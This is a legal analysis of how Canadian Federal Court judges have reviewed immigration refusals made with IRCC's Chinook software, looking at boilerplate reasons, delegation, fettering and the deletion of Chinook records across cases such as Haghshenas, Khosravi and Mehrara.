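Who made a decision, and whether they made it freely, are also separate legal questions under the rules on delegation and fettering. If a clerk with no authority wrote a flawless refusal and an officer signed it unread, a judge who looked only at the reasons would uphold it, even though the officer never exercised the power Parliament conferred. Fettering can be just as hard to detect from the reasons, because an officer who treats a risk warning as binding can still write a sensible paragraph about the applicant's finances.

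IRCC insists that Chinook does not make decisions, and it defends these refusals as the officers' own work. The government can therefore hardly use the 2015 provision on automated decisions to argue that an officer's own consideration was unnecessary.

Tao's broader objection is that process affects substance. He quotes the legal scholar Kate Glover Berger, who considers the two "inextricably knitted together". Tao uses boilerplate as an example. A judge who sees stock wording in a refusal will ask whether it fits the evidence in that file. But the wording may be there because the department chose to handle a whole group of applicants in bulk, and the judge will not learn this from a single set of reasons. Tao finds Justice Brown's certainty premature, though he accepts that an applicant with so little evidence was perhaps bound to lose.

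The remark is correct, and fairly modest, if it means that using AI does not by itself invalidate a decision. It is wrong if it means that judges need never ask how an officer reached a decision. Justice Brown did not follow that broader reading himself, since his first reason for calling AI irrelevant was a fact about process, namely that an officer had made the decision. His conclusion would have been much harder to defend if the evidence had shown that software made the decision and an officer merely issued it.

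Karas and Asadi also prefer a narrow reading, in which *Haghshenas* does not make technology immune from scrutiny. Even read narrowly, the ruling leaves two large questions open. Fasken asks in its bulletin how much human input a decision needs to count as human-made, and Torkin Manes' *When AI starts making administrative decisions*, another law firm's commentary, lists the permissible extent of delegation to AI as unresolved. Justice Brown did not need to answer either question because he took it as established that the officer had made the decision.

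### Raja and the demand for a specific failure

Less than two months later, another Federal Court judge gave a more careful answer in *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Raja, who was 67, had run a Pakistani restaurant in Abadan, Iran, for three decades and wanted to open another in Georgina, Ontario. Yazdani, again acting for the applicant, argued that Chinook extracts information from many files at once and generates notes in "a fraction of the time", so nobody had adequately assessed Raja's application.

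The government replied that Raja had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to omit a key consideration or had deprived Raja of the right to have his case heard. Justice Shirzad Ahmed agreed. He wrote that Raja was free to show how the tool had specifically made the process unfair, but had provided no evidence that it had.

*Raja* is a better guide than *Haghshenas*, which Justice Ahmed did not cite in his *Raja* judgment. Under his approach, the software matters if it causes a recognized legal error, and the applicant has to prove that it did. Prehar reads the judgment as an invitation to bring a challenge with proper evidence. Justice Ahmed's observation that Chinook "is not intended to" assess evidence or make decisions is less persuasive, because a tool can affect how carefully officers read even if no one intended it to.

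The file contained one possible sign of careless reading. The officer wrote that Raja was not listed as a current director of his company, but the articles of incorporation listed him as one. Justice Ahmed called this a minor error, since the documents still did not show what share of the company Raja owned and the officer had other grounds for refusal. He did not discuss whether Chinook had anything to do with it. An officer could easily make that mistake without the software, so the error alone would not have proved that Chinook caused it. Raja had no means of showing that link, which illustrates how hard the test is to meet.

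### A long line of similar cases

Several more judgments followed in 2023, including *Ardestani*, *Zargar* and *Shirkavand*. That October, Justice Andrew Little of the Federal Court listed these three with *Haghshenas* and *Raja* in *Jamali v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) as cases with the same or very similar fairness arguments. He considered the question independently and agreed with his colleagues.

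Saeed Jamali, who worked in the IT department of an Iranian bank, had applied to start a consulting business near Vancouver. Yazdani, his lawyer, asked the court to presume that "not enough human input" had gone into the refusal. Justice Little called this speculative because Jamali had filed no evidence about what Chinook does. He was surely right to reject the presumption, which would have reversed the burden of proof in every case that involved the tool, including those in which an officer had read every page.

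The government had filed two affidavits in *Jamali*, one of which traced the application through IRCC's system. An officer in Edmonton had looked at the application first and referred it to Ankara for a closer review of the business plan and finances. The officer who decided it was on temporary assignment in Ankara because of high volumes. Neither witness was that officer, and Yazdani did not cross-examine them. He gave up a chance to question them under oath about Chinook, though they may not have known how the deciding officer had used it.

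The agreement among these judges is less significant than it looks. Tao counts nine related cases, brought mainly by one lawyer using nearly identical arguments, with little evidence about the software. The judgments establish that a general complaint about Chinook will fail, but they give little indication of how a well-prepared one would fare.

The HR Insider article describes two study permit cases from 2024 in which applicants tried variations on this argument. In *Kumar*, the applicant complained that the officer's notes mentioned Chinook "without further explanation or context". The court cited *Haghshenas* and repeated that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision, which extended the principle to a case in which the officer had recorded using the tool.

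In the other case, *Luk*, the applicant wanted to study baking and pastry arts. He questioned whether an officer had signed the refusal, because the only signature was the initials "KL", which he suggested might belong to "an administrative assistant filling in for the computer". The court found no evidence that anyone had used AI or an algorithm, and held that the record showed that a visa officer had made the decision and given reasons. It added that AI assistance would not in itself have been unfair, and that fairness would depend on the procedure followed and the reasons given in the particular case. That reasoning leaves more room than *Haghshenas* to ask how the officer worked. The court also accepted two initials as a sufficient signature when there was no evidence that they belonged to someone other than an officer.

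### Clear evidence

By the end of 2024 judges had begun to say that applicants lacked "clear evidence". A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, traces the phrase through two cases. In *Espinosa Cotacachi*, the applicant argued that an officer had refused her and her relatives so quickly, and for such similar reasons, that he or she must have left the decision to Chinook. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. It dismissed the rest of her argument as speculation.

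The second case was the Federal Court's *Pjetracaj c. Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l’Immigration* (2025). Pal Pjetracaj, an Albanian, wanted to visit his son and first grandchild in Canada. He argued that the officer had improperly delegated the decision to Chinook, and that using the tool should displace the presumption that the officer had considered the evidence. To support this, he submitted a few pages of a 2019 article by government lawyers and policy analysts. Justice Avvy Go refused to admit them, partly because the article described the automation pilot for visitor visa applications from China and India, not Chinook, and expressly said that the pilot involved no automatic refusals. Pjetracaj's lawyer did not pursue the delegation argument at the hearing.

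Justice Go held that an officer's use of Chinook does not "in itself and without clear evidence" call the fairness or reasonableness of a decision into question. Justice Go presented this as something the court had repeatedly held, although the Mondaq commentary suggests that it may be a new standard of proof, and Pjetracaj would have failed any standard. The commentary also wrongly states that there was no evidence the officer had used Chinook. The officer's notes recorded its use, but Pjetracaj lacked evidence that Chinook had made the decision.

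In *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Jamali* and *Pjetracaj*, the officers' notes dealt with particular facts in the applicants' documents. The officer in *Pjetracaj*, for example, noticed that the applicant had deposited US$10,000 in his account the day before the bank issued his statement. These refusals might well have survived even if the court had been more suspicious of Chinook. Applicants had more success when the officers' reasons did not fit the evidence, as in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* in 2023 and *Mehrara* in 2024, but none of these applicants had to prove what the software had done.

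IRCC holds most of the evidence an applicant would need to prove it. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants must show how the technology affected their case, but often cannot get the information they would need. The Mondaq commentary raises the possibility of applicants hiring IT experts and questioning the officer, which would be expensive for a visitor visa case. IRCC also deletes Chinook spreadsheets every day, which makes proof harder. Applicants may now also be less likely to learn that an officer used Chinook at all. In July 2025, IRCC began a pilot that sends applicants the officer's decision notes with the refusal, but Tao reports that these notes leave out the Chinook disclosure found in GCMS.

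The person challenging a decision normally carries the burden of proof, and judges can't assume that every officer who uses a spreadsheet has stopped exercising judgment. But an applicant's failure to prove the link is weak evidence that there was none when the department holds the relevant records or has deleted them.

### No appellate ruling

No appellate court appears to have ruled on the principle in *Haghshenas*. An appeal would need a certified question, and the judges certified none in *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Jamali* or *Pjetracaj*. In *Haghshenas*, neither side proposed one. Prehar expected the Federal Court to eventually certify a question on whether the use of AI makes a decision unfair, but the two case-law reviews Karas published in July 2026, one with Asadi, discuss only Federal Court rulings. Judges of that court usually follow one another's decisions but are not strictly bound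 to, so one could still depart from *Haghshenas* on better evidence.

*Kamyab*, a 2026 decision about another C11 entrepreneur, showed no sign of that. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports that the court upheld the refusal and rejected claims of inadequate reasons and "mass refusal". The "mass refusal" claim resembles the older complaint about Chinook, since both are allegations that officers dealt with a category of people instead of an individual.

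Karas calls *Haghshenas* the leading authority and says later cases have reaffirmed it. He considers the critical question to be whether a human officer ultimately exercised the power to decide. This differs slightly from the ruling itself, in which Justice Brown treated the officer's role as an established fact and then asked whether the decision was reasonable. Karas's version is more useful to applicants because it lets them contest the officer's role if they have evidence.

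## Written reasons as proof that an officer considered the application

The applicants who overturned Chinook-assisted refusals did so by challenging the officer's written reasons, which a judge can check without knowing what was on the officer's screen. If an officer writes three sentences about a study plan, the judge can compare them with the plan itself.

### Why judges start with the reasons

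In *Baker* (1999), a case about a woman seeking to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds, the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials should generally give written reasons for important decisions. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (Creates and Trecroce, 2025), a paper from an Ottawa law firm, traces the present law from that case to *Vavilov*. The reasons in *Baker* were a junior officer's notes, which were hostile enough for the Court to find an appearance of bias. An officer picking from a list of approved sentences would be unlikely to reveal such hostility.

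*Baker* also required officials to be "alert, alive and sensitive" to important points that a person raises. In *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, Daly likens this phrase to *Vavilov*'s requirement that reasons respond to what the applicant said. Visa applicants soon benefited from that requirement. In *Singh* (2022), which Creates and Trecroce quote, Justice Diner of the Federal Court wrote that visa officers deserve deference "only where their findings have at least a modicum of justification". He refused to supply reasoning that the officer had left out.

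The judge reads the refusal letter together with the GCMS notes, then looks at what the applicant submitted on each ground of refusal. The file can help the judge make sense of a brief remark, but neither the file nor the government's lawyer can supply a ground that the officer never gave. The court sent back a study permit refusal in *Bista* (2026) partly for this reason, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister’s counsel can’t replace*.

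Federal Court judges have copied much the same summary of these principles from one visa ruling to another since *Nesarzadeh* in 2023. It appears in *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, where the applicants challenged an officer's stock sentences. The judges then apply the summary to the facts, so nobody takes the copying as a sign that they weren't thinking.

### Safarian and Khosravi

Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer from Iran, wanted to take a Master of Business Administration at University Canada West. The officer refused his application in notes made up largely of sentences that Justice Sébastien Grammond had seen many times and that seemed to him to come from Chinook. In *Safarian*, the Federal Court (2023) held that boilerplate "is not in itself objectionable", but that the court must be satisfied that the officer "turned their minds to the facts of the case". A stock sentence that was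 reasonable in one case may be unreasonable in another because the evidence is different.

Apart from the boilerplate, the officer had three specific concerns. Safarian's earlier studies were in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and his employer's letter promised him a promotion without mentioning a raise. Justice Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic". People often take an MBA after a degree in something else and a few years of work. The judge thought that the officer, in citing the seven years, was in effect asking "why study further if you already have a job". A higher position is a benefit even if the letter doesn't mention the salary.

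The officer's worst reasoning was in the part of the notes about Safarian. Someone had apparently read the employer's letter closely enough to notice what it left out. *Safarian* is usually cited for its remarks on boilerplate, but the officer may well have considered the file and reasoned badly about it.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered the better argument that the promotion might not change Safarian's work much, because the duties in the employer's letter matched those in his CV almost word for word. The Federal Court would not consider this, because the officer had never mentioned it and the letter could be read in two ways. The government had also stopped defending the officer's finding that Safarian lacked proof of funds, and said instead that the officer had meant the course was not worth the money.

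Five days later, in *Khosravi*, the Federal Court (2023) considered a decision by an officer who had overlooked the main purpose of an application. Kimia Khosravi had trained as an engineer, worked in oil and gas and earned an MBA. She then began working part-time as a tour guide and eventually left engineering for tourism. She explained in her study plan that she wanted a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management so that she could build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer replied in three stock sentences that she had already studied at a higher level, that the program seemed redundant and that it was not reasonable given its cost.

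Each sentence could be a fair point about some applicants, but a person changing careers often has to study at a lower level, and guiding tours is different from running a hotel. Justice Grammond, who heard this case too, thought the officer could have explained the supposed redundancy "perhaps in one sentence". Because that sentence was missing, he believed that "the officer simply did not consider the facts".

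Judges rarely make such a direct finding about what an officer did. Justice Grammond went further and suggested that the officer had selected a few facts and produced the reasons by "ticking boxes". That description nearly fits Chinook's notes generator, and the officer had used Chinook, according to GCMS. Even so, he wrote that he did not know whether the tool had caused the problem. He said only that officers who use such tools must still consider an application fully, and that if a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of it, the decision may well be unreasonable.

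The warning about truncated vision therefore did not affect the result. Khosravi won because the officer's reasons did not address her plan, and given the same reasons, she would have won even if the officer had not used a spreadsheet. The following year, the court overturned Fatemah Mehrara's refusal because of a similar mismatch between the reasons and her study and career plan.

### "No significant family ties"

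Muhammad Yousuf Shaikh, a mechanical engineer with a managerial job at a ceramics company in Karachi, applied for a study permit to take a master's degree in management at Trent University. After an officer refused the application, he represented himself in court and made no argument about software. In *Shaikh*, the Federal Court (2024) quoted the officer's notes in full. They consist of seven short sentences and contain no facts about Shaikh. The officer reported reviewing the application, found that he lacked significant family ties outside Canada and that his purpose was not consistent with a temporary stay, and refused it.

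Shaikh was divorced with no children and lived with his parents and younger brother. Justice Nicholas McHaffie found the statement about family ties "unintelligible" given those facts. He agreed with the government that boilerplate alone does not make a decision unreasonable, but he found that this decision contained no analysis and that its statement on one of the two grounds directly contradicted the evidence. The government suggested several reasons an officer might have been dissatisfied with the application, but Justice McHaffie replied that these were attempts to create an analysis the officer had not made.

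Justice Gascon quoted the passage about Shaikh's family when he ruled for Farhad Taghizadeh, whose parents and sisters lived in the same Iranian city as Taghizadeh. Again, nobody argued about software, and the Federal Court could decide the case without knowing whether the officer had used any. The officer had at least recorded that Taghizadeh was unmarried and had no dependants. An officer could learn that an applicant is unmarried from a Chinook column and read nothing else, but many officers must also have overlooked family forms before 2018.

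*Farajollahi*, which the Federal Court (2026) decided in March, involved almost the same notes. Peyman Farajollahi, a plastic surgeon in Tehran, had applied to visit his sister in Toronto with his young daughter. His parents lived next door to him, and another sister also lived in Tehran. He had visited Canada three times and gone home each time. The officer found that he had significant family ties in Canada but none outside it, and gave identical reasons for refusing the daughter. Justice Benoit Duchesne set both refusals aside because the officer had not explained why one sister in Toronto counted for more than two parents and a sister in Tehran.

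The notes in *Shaikh* contain the same stray full stop as those in *Haghshenas* and *Mehrara*. The notes from Farajollahi's refusal in December 2024 have a comma instead. Somebody seems to have corrected the punctuation in the shared text without changing the wording.

An applicant with relatives at home can still lose. Ehsan Ataollahi, who was 35 and single, wanted to visit his sister in Canada with his father while his mother stayed in Iran. In January 2026 the Federal Court (2026) upheld a refusal for lack of significant family ties outside Canada. Justice Negar Azmudeh reasoned that the officer knew about the mother but had no information about her relationship with her son. Ataollahi's sister had sworn in a declaration that their mother was attached to him, but that version was not in the officer's file. His lawyer also did not attend the hearing.

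This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Taghizadeh*, where a list of relatives was enough. Most of Ataollahi's close family would have been in Canada during the trip, which may explain the different result, but few people would think to document that they are close to their mother. Justice Azmudeh was less forgiving of the officer in a later case, and in September 2026 set aside the refusal of a visa to Seema Kumar, who wanted to attend her nephew's baptism in Montreal. *Canada Visa Refusal Overturned After Officer Ignored Key Evidence* (Singh, 2026) reports that the officer doubted Kumar's finances, among other things, without addressing statements from eleven bank accounts with deposits that she put at more than $90,000.

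### When boilerplate is enough

The Federal Court (2025) decided *Rezvani Gilkolaei* a year and a half after *Khosravi*. The officer had refused a study permit in six stock sentences, and the only one with any content said that the applicant had not shown how the program would benefit her. This time Justice Grammond upheld the refusal because her application was mostly boilerplate as well, holding that the officer was "entitled to respond to boilerplate with boilerplate". She had sent no CV, her employer's letter did not describe the job it was offering, and her study plan said little more than that she wanted to study business administration to work in that field.

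So whether a given sentence is adequate depends on what the applicant sent. Justice Phuong Ngo stated the general test in *Akhoondian* (2025), in a passage the Federal Court quoted in *Farajollahi*. Boilerplate can be enough if the judge can understand the decision by reading it with the file, but not if the judge would have to speculate about the officer's reasons or fill them in. The test helps applicants who send detailed evidence, but an officer who gave a thin file no thought would easily pass it.

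A relevant fact in an officer's reasons supports only the finding it relates to. Glory Barikder wanted to spend three weeks in Canada with her parents and help her father recover from a car accident. An officer refused her application, doubting her finances in mostly stock wording but noting in brackets that her statement showed recent lump-sum deposits. In *Barikder*, the Federal Court (2026) accepted that this note made the finding about her own money understandable, since her bank statement showed one very large, unexplained deposit. But her father had promised to pay for the trip and had sent pay stubs and bank records. The officer did not mention them, and Justice McHaffie set the refusal aside.

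Reasons that sound specific can also fail to show that an officer considered the application. Vania Safaie, an Iranian 16-year-old, wanted to finish high school in Toronto and then study music because, as a woman, she could not have the career she wanted in Iran. The officer wrote that her plan made "sweeping statements" about the value of Canadian education. Schmitz (2024) reports in *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl’s application* that Justice Angus Grant found this summary inaccurate. The officer had described a typical weak study plan instead of the one Safaie wrote.

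Zahra Akbar Pour Shandiz was a restaurant manager with a law degree whose family's restaurant business in Iran had offered to make her director of operations once she had an MBA. In the notes, the officer criticized the employer's letter for not explaining why she needed to study abroad, but did not mention her six-page study plan, which appeared to explain this. In *Akbar Pour Shandiz* (2026), the Federal Court relied on *Cepeda-Gutierrez* and found that the officer appeared not to have reviewed the plan. The government argued that the plan was too vague to help her. Justice Darren Thorne agreed that this would have been a valid reason if the officer had given it.

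### Refused again

Safaie and Akbar Pour Shandiz were each challenging a second refusal, issued after the government had agreed to reconsider the first. Subash Kumar and his wife Rashmi, who wanted to visit their two children studying in Canada, were refused three times. Their lawyer, Fateh, recounts in *When Justice Requires Persistence* that the government settled two court challenges by agreeing to reconsider, and that officers then refused the couple again on essentially the same reasoning. The couple won in March 2026 because the officer had focused on the children in Canada and failed to engage with the parents' work, business and family obligations in India. The court also awarded them $1,000 in costs, which is rare in immigration cases.

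Justice Grant cited a December 2025 letter from CILA, the immigration lawyers' association, which complained that officers were refusing a growing number of reconsidered applications on identical grounds. Two officers who each read the same file may agree, but they are less likely to both overlook the same evidence, especially when the applicant had just gone to court over it. A simpler explanation would be that officers reused the earlier refusal, though nobody has shown that they did so in these cases.

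### One application, three refusals

An invented example may help to separate what the court requires from what its test can prove. Salma, a 29-year-old pharmacy assistant in Amman, applies to take a one-year diploma in health administration in Halifax. She is single and lives with her parents and brother. Her bank statement shows enough money for the year, but most of it arrived in one deposit two weeks before she applied. Her father has sent a letter saying that he gave her the money after selling a van, with the sale contract attached. An officer might refuse her in any of these ways:

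- **Pure boilerplate:** "The applicant does not have significant family ties outside Canada. The purpose of the visit is not consistent with a temporary stay."
- **Boilerplate with a relevant fact:** "I am not satisfied with the proof of funds. The bank statement shows a recent lump sum, and its origin is unclear."
- **A direct answer:** "The father says the deposit came from selling a van. The contract shows a price of less than half the deposit, and nothing explains the rest. Without that money the applicant cannot pay her tuition. Her family ties in Amman do not resolve this concern."

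A court would probably set aside the boilerplate refusal, as in *Shaikh*, because Salma lives with her family in Amman and the officer has not said why they don't count. It would probably also set aside the refusal with the note about the lump sum, because the officer calls the money's origin unclear without dealing with her father's letter, which explains it. If she had sent only the bank statement, the court would probably uphold that refusal. It would probably uphold the direct answer too. A judge might find it harsh, but can follow the reasoning from the contract to the unpaid tuition and is not allowed to reweigh the evidence.

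Suppose the officer who used pure boilerplate had read the whole file, compared the contract with the deposit, and then clicked two listed grounds because there were sixty applications left. Suppose also that a language model had written the direct answer, and the other officer had pasted it into GCMS without opening the contract. The court would set aside the refusal by the officer who had considered Salma's evidence and uphold the refusal by the one who had not.

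### What good reasons leave unproven

Written reasons can show that the evidence supports a conclusion, but not how the officer reached it. Specific reasons used to be good evidence that the officer had read the application, because refusing in general terms was quicker than inventing convincing details about, for example, a van and a contract.

Chinook's fixed list of sentences weakens this inference only slightly, because readers can recognize stock wording. Language models are a more serious problem because they can read a file like Salma's and write a paragraph about her evidence in seconds. They also make mistakes, and a 2026 refusal that contained invented facts suggests that such mistakes can reveal careless use. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a judge had found a refugee adjudicator's decision undermined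 by a citation to something that did not exist. People also get citations wrong, so the error does not prove that software wrote the reasons, and an accurate paragraph by a language model would contain no such error.

Written reasons are now better evidence that an officer failed to consider something than that the officer considered it. If the notes don't mention a six-page study plan, it is still fair to suspect that nobody read it, whether a person or software wrote them. If the notes discuss the plan intelligently, a judge can be confident that it was taken into account, but less confident than before that the officer did so. Rulings against boilerplate could make this problem worse if IRCC responded by giving officers software that writes better reasons instead of more time to read.

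Giving more applicants written reasons won't prove that an officer considered their applications. In May 2026 IRCC extended its practice of sending officers' notes with refusals to most permanent residence applications, which saves applicants from having to request their files to find out why they were refused. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) tells applicants that the note is "written by the officer who made the final decision". But an officer who selects three sentences from a menu has written the note only in a loose sense, and an applicant can't tell from reading it whether the officer did that.

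### Justification or private thoughts

The usual reply is that courts review the justification for a decision and should not investigate the official's private thoughts. There are good reasons for this view. An officer's later account of their own thinking may be mistaken or self-serving. An applicant who receives an accurate answer to their evidence knows what went wrong and can fix it in a new application. If the answer is sound, it is not obvious that the applicant loses anything when the officer finds it in a draft.

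Canadian courts take a similar view of copying by judges. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a case about a child who suffered brain damage at birth, the trial judge took 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs directly from the plaintiffs' submissions, according to Double Aspect's *What They Said* (2013). The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was not good practice but was not enough to set the judgment aside. The test, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), is whether a reasonable person would conclude from the judgment that the judge had not put their mind to the issues and decided them independently. Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever* quotes the Court as saying that crediting the source "tells us nothing" about whether the judge considered the issues.

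The comparison only partly helps the government. A trial judge hears the case in open court, in front of both sides, so there is other evidence that the judge paid attention. A visa officer normally decides alone, on the written application, so if the notes use borrowed wording, very little else in the file shows what the officer did.

Judges also don't look only at justification. In *Safarian*, the court asked whether officers had turned their minds to the facts, and in *Khosravi* it found that an officer had not. The rule against after-the-fact reasons is an even bigger problem for the reply. In *Safarian*, *Shaikh* and *Akbar Pour Shandiz*, government lawyers offered explanations that were at least arguable, but the judges refused to consider them because the officers had not given them. It would be odd to refuse them on that ground if only the quality of the justification mattered.

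That rule surely exists partly because Parliament gave the decision to the officer and not to the government's lawyer, though it has other grounds, such as letting applicants know the case against them before they pay for a lawyer. Software that writes a justification after an officer has clicked "refuse" does much the same job as the government's lawyer, only earlier. Because the text is already in GCMS when the case reaches court, the judge would treat it as the officer's own.

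## Sworn testimony and missing software records: Ocran and Mehrara

Someone who doubts that an officer's reasoning recorded in GCMS is what the officer actually thought can question the officer under oath, or ask for the records the software made while the officer was working. Canadian litigants have tried both. In *Ocran* (2022), the government volunteered sworn evidence about Chinook and asked the Federal Court to rule on the government's practice of discarding the tool's spreadsheets, but the judge declined. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants cross-examined the officer and filed more than a thousand pages about the software. They lost on almost everything they argued about Chinook, but won the case because the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence.

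### A test case without a dispute

In December 2020, an officer in Shanghai refused Abigail Ocran a study permit for a two-year business diploma at Bow Valley College in Calgary. Ocran, who was 28, lived in Ghana with her parents and two sisters. She had tried twice to join the police and had worked as a cashier and in her mother's trading business. Her uncle, a taxi driver in Calgary, had promised to pay for everything.

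Her lawyer, Edos Omorotionmwan, challenged the refusal on ordinary grounds. Balakrishnan reports that the government disclosed its use of Chinook after the case had begun. A department must give the court a certified tribunal record, the file of relevant documents behind the decision. IRCC does not keep Chinook spreadsheets, so they never appear in that record. The government then asked for a ruling on whether this made its records deficient, and supported the request with an affidavit from Andie Daponte, the IRCC director who helped create the tool.

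IRCC's committee briefing *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) calls *Ocran* a "test case" chosen to address this issue. In *Canada Study Permit Litigation* (2022), legal scholar Gideon Christian describes a broader aim of getting a judge's approval for using Chinook at all. The government may have tried before. An access-to-information request published with IRCC's *A-2021-70080* (2022) mentions a Daponte affidavit from about April 2021 in *Zahra*. That may be the case immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed described to Balakrishnan, in which a similar affidavit disclosed the tool and the parties later settled.

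Omorotionmwan urged the court to disregard the affidavit, but he cross-examined Daponte on it. When he asked whether Chinook had caused a rise in study permit refusals, Daponte did not answer, on the advice of the government's lawyer. Much of what outsiders know about the tool, including the daily deletion of spreadsheets, comes from this testimony. It is good evidence of how IRCC designed Chinook and what it told officers to do, but Daponte was not the officer in Shanghai, so it is poor evidence of what happened to Ocran's file.

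The Federal Court (2022) refused to issue the ruling the government wanted. Justice Andrew Little noted that the parties did not dispute what the record contained or how the officer had prepared the notes. The government had acknowledged that the issue was unrelated to the merits of Ocran's case. It had not filed its own application or shown a legal basis for what would have been an advisory opinion. The judge did not decide whether the record was complete or the affidavit was admissible, and left the issue for a case with "a live dispute on the facts".

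Justice Little upheld the refusal itself, though he found two faults in it that he thought were not serious enough to invalidate it. The officer had wrongly counted Ocran's lack of travel against her, and had listed facts about her study plan with "no real understanding of why they lead to that conclusion". He found the financial grounds for refusal more persuasive. The course would cost about $58,000 over two years, and the uncle had about $25,000 in cash, with most of his savings in a registered investment account that was harder to draw on.

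The judge also accepted that one uncle in Calgary could outweigh four close relatives in Ghana, since the uncle was paying for everything. Four years later, Peyman Farajollahi, the surgeon from Tehran, won his case because the officer had not explained a similar imbalance. The officer's notes on Ocran were fuller than many of the stock refusals that courts have since set aside, but a judge less willing to infer the officer's reasoning about the study plan might still have ruled for her.

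### The evidence in Mehrara

In 2021 Moayyed told Balakrishnan that a court might be unable to review a decision if a lawyer could not get the officer's notes. Three years later she was representing Fatemah Mehrara and her son. Her expert witness was William Tao, another critic quoted in Balakrishnan's article.

The officer who had refused the two applications swore an affidavit and was cross-examined on it. The judges in *Haghshenas* and *Jamali* cited no such evidence from the deciding officer. The judge in this case drew on an affidavit by Daponte for the department's account of Chinook.

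Tao's affidavit ran to 1,105 pages, of which 1,046 were exhibits. The government asked the court to strike all of it as argument and legal opinion. On judicial review, judges normally consider only the evidence the decision-maker had, but they make exceptions for general background, evidence of procedural defects, and evidence that the decision-maker had no support for a finding. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court (2024) admitted the affidavit because it helped explain the technology and supported the fairness arguments. Justice Michael Battista agreed that many passages were argumentative and gave those no weight. He did not list them, so it is hard to tell how much of Tao's own analysis he discounted.

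Some of the exhibits helped the government. Justice Battista relied on Tao's affidavit for evidence of a firewall between ITAT's findings and the risk indicators in Chinook when he declined to find a problem with the indicators. Tao also acknowledged not knowing whether Chinook still showed officers historical trend information as of November 2023. The judge concluded that the absence of this information from the record raised no concern. That conclusion seems hasty, because an outside researcher would be unlikely to know what was on an officer's screen. Daponte or the officer could have settled the point. The judge may have thought their evidence already did, since he accepted that everything in the spreadsheets except working notes was also in GCMS.

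### Whether Chinook tied the officer's hands

Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. The applicants had no direct proof, such as an instruction to treat the tool's output as binding or an admission by the officer that she had done so. They relied instead on three reasons to doubt the officer's expertise and credibility.

The applicants first complained that she had not produced Chinook's user manuals. Justice Battista of the Federal Court saw no reasonable connection between missing training materials and her ability to decide independently. A manual could matter in another case, for example if it contained instructions on how much weight to give a warning. But the applicants already had at least one Chinook manual, which the judge quoted from Tao's exhibits, and he mentioned no instructions in it about what officers should decide.

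The applicants also noticed that the officer's affidavit resembled another officer's affidavit in a similar case. The judge replied that the lawyer who helped draft it may have chosen the wording, and that this did not mean the officer lacked personal knowledge. He was right that the resemblance proves little about fettering, but it does make the affidavit less useful to the government. A visa officer who has handled many files since the refusal may well remember nothing about this one, and would then be swearing to her usual practice. If a lawyer also chose the words, the affidavit has much the same weakness as boilerplate in a refusal, because it may be true but reveals little about this application. The remedy is cross-examination, which the applicants had.

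Finally, they had calculated how little time the officer could have spent on the file. The government disputed the figure, and the judge found that it rested on untested assumptions. He called the whole fettering argument speculative.

Two of the three points were aimed at a different complaint. An officer who skims a file in a hurry may miss part of it without treating anything as binding. Justice Battista did not say this, but he seems to have recognized it, because he went on to describe the applicants' "main concern" as the chance that Chinook's summaries had led the officer to overlook some of what they sent.

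### The presumption survives

On that basis, the applicants asked the court to stop presuming that the officer had considered all the evidence in any case processed with Chinook.

The Federal Court refused. The presumption is much older than the software, and it exists because officials would otherwise have to list and analyse every document in a file. Justice Battista also thought the presumption did applicants less harm than they feared. They must show that the officer failed to consider important evidence, but this should not be onerous when the evidence bears directly on the decision. They do not need the officer's whole file, because the "presence or absence of an analysis" in the reasons is enough to show whether the officer considered the evidence.

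The Federal Court drew the same inference from absence in Zahra Akbar Pour Shandiz's case, and that point is well supported. The point about presence is weaker because software can now draft such an analysis.

Dropping the presumption might not have achieved much anyway. The government would then have had to prove that officers considered the evidence, most obviously with an affidavit from the officer. To challenge that affidavit, an applicant would have had to cross-examine the officer, as Mehrara's lawyer had already done with the presumption in place. The change would have created a good deal of paperwork for the government and might have encouraged IRCC to keep better records, but most applicants would still have faced a confident statement that the officer had read everything.

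### Asking for records that no longer exist

The applicants also argued that the certified tribunal record was incomplete. It contained no working notes, risk indicators or spreadsheets from Chinook, so the court could not see what the officer had seen.

Courts have overturned decisions because of an incomplete record, but in the earlier cases that Justice Battista discussed, applicants had sent evidence that was missing from the record, and nobody could tell whether it had reached the decision-maker. Mehrara's complaint concerned Chinook material that the officer had but the court did not, so any defect lay in the court's review, not in how the officer handled the application.

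The Federal Court held that the proper route was a motion for production under Rule 17 of its immigration rules, which requires the record to contain "all relevant documents" that the tribunal, here the visa office, has in its possession or control. The applicants had not brought a motion because they considered it pointless. IRCC had not preserved the material, so a judge could not order IRCC to produce it.

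Justice Battista thought they should still have brought a motion. If a motion produces nothing, the judge at the main hearing can still ask whether the missing information leaves the decision without proper justification, accountability and transparency. He quoted Justice David Stratas of the Federal Court of Appeal, who had warned that withholding the material behind a decision raises "the spectre of immunization", because nobody can then test the decision. So a motion can be worth bringing even when the applicant knows it will fail, because it obliges the department to admit formally that the records are gone and gives the judge a reason to ask how their absence affects the decision.

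Both sides had argued the point at length, so the judge decided it as if they had brought the motion. The deciding question was relevance. The Federal Court of Appeal had held in a 2023 railway case that relevance depends on the "real essence" of the application that starts the court case. Mehrara's application had alleged that the refusal was unreasonable on the evidence and that the officer had failed to give reasons. Her lawyer had raised Chinook as a "preliminary issue" when seeking leave, and turned it into arguments about fettering and the incomplete record only after the court granted it. The judge found that the essence of the case was still a mismatch between the evidence and the reasons, and that he needed only those two things to decide it.

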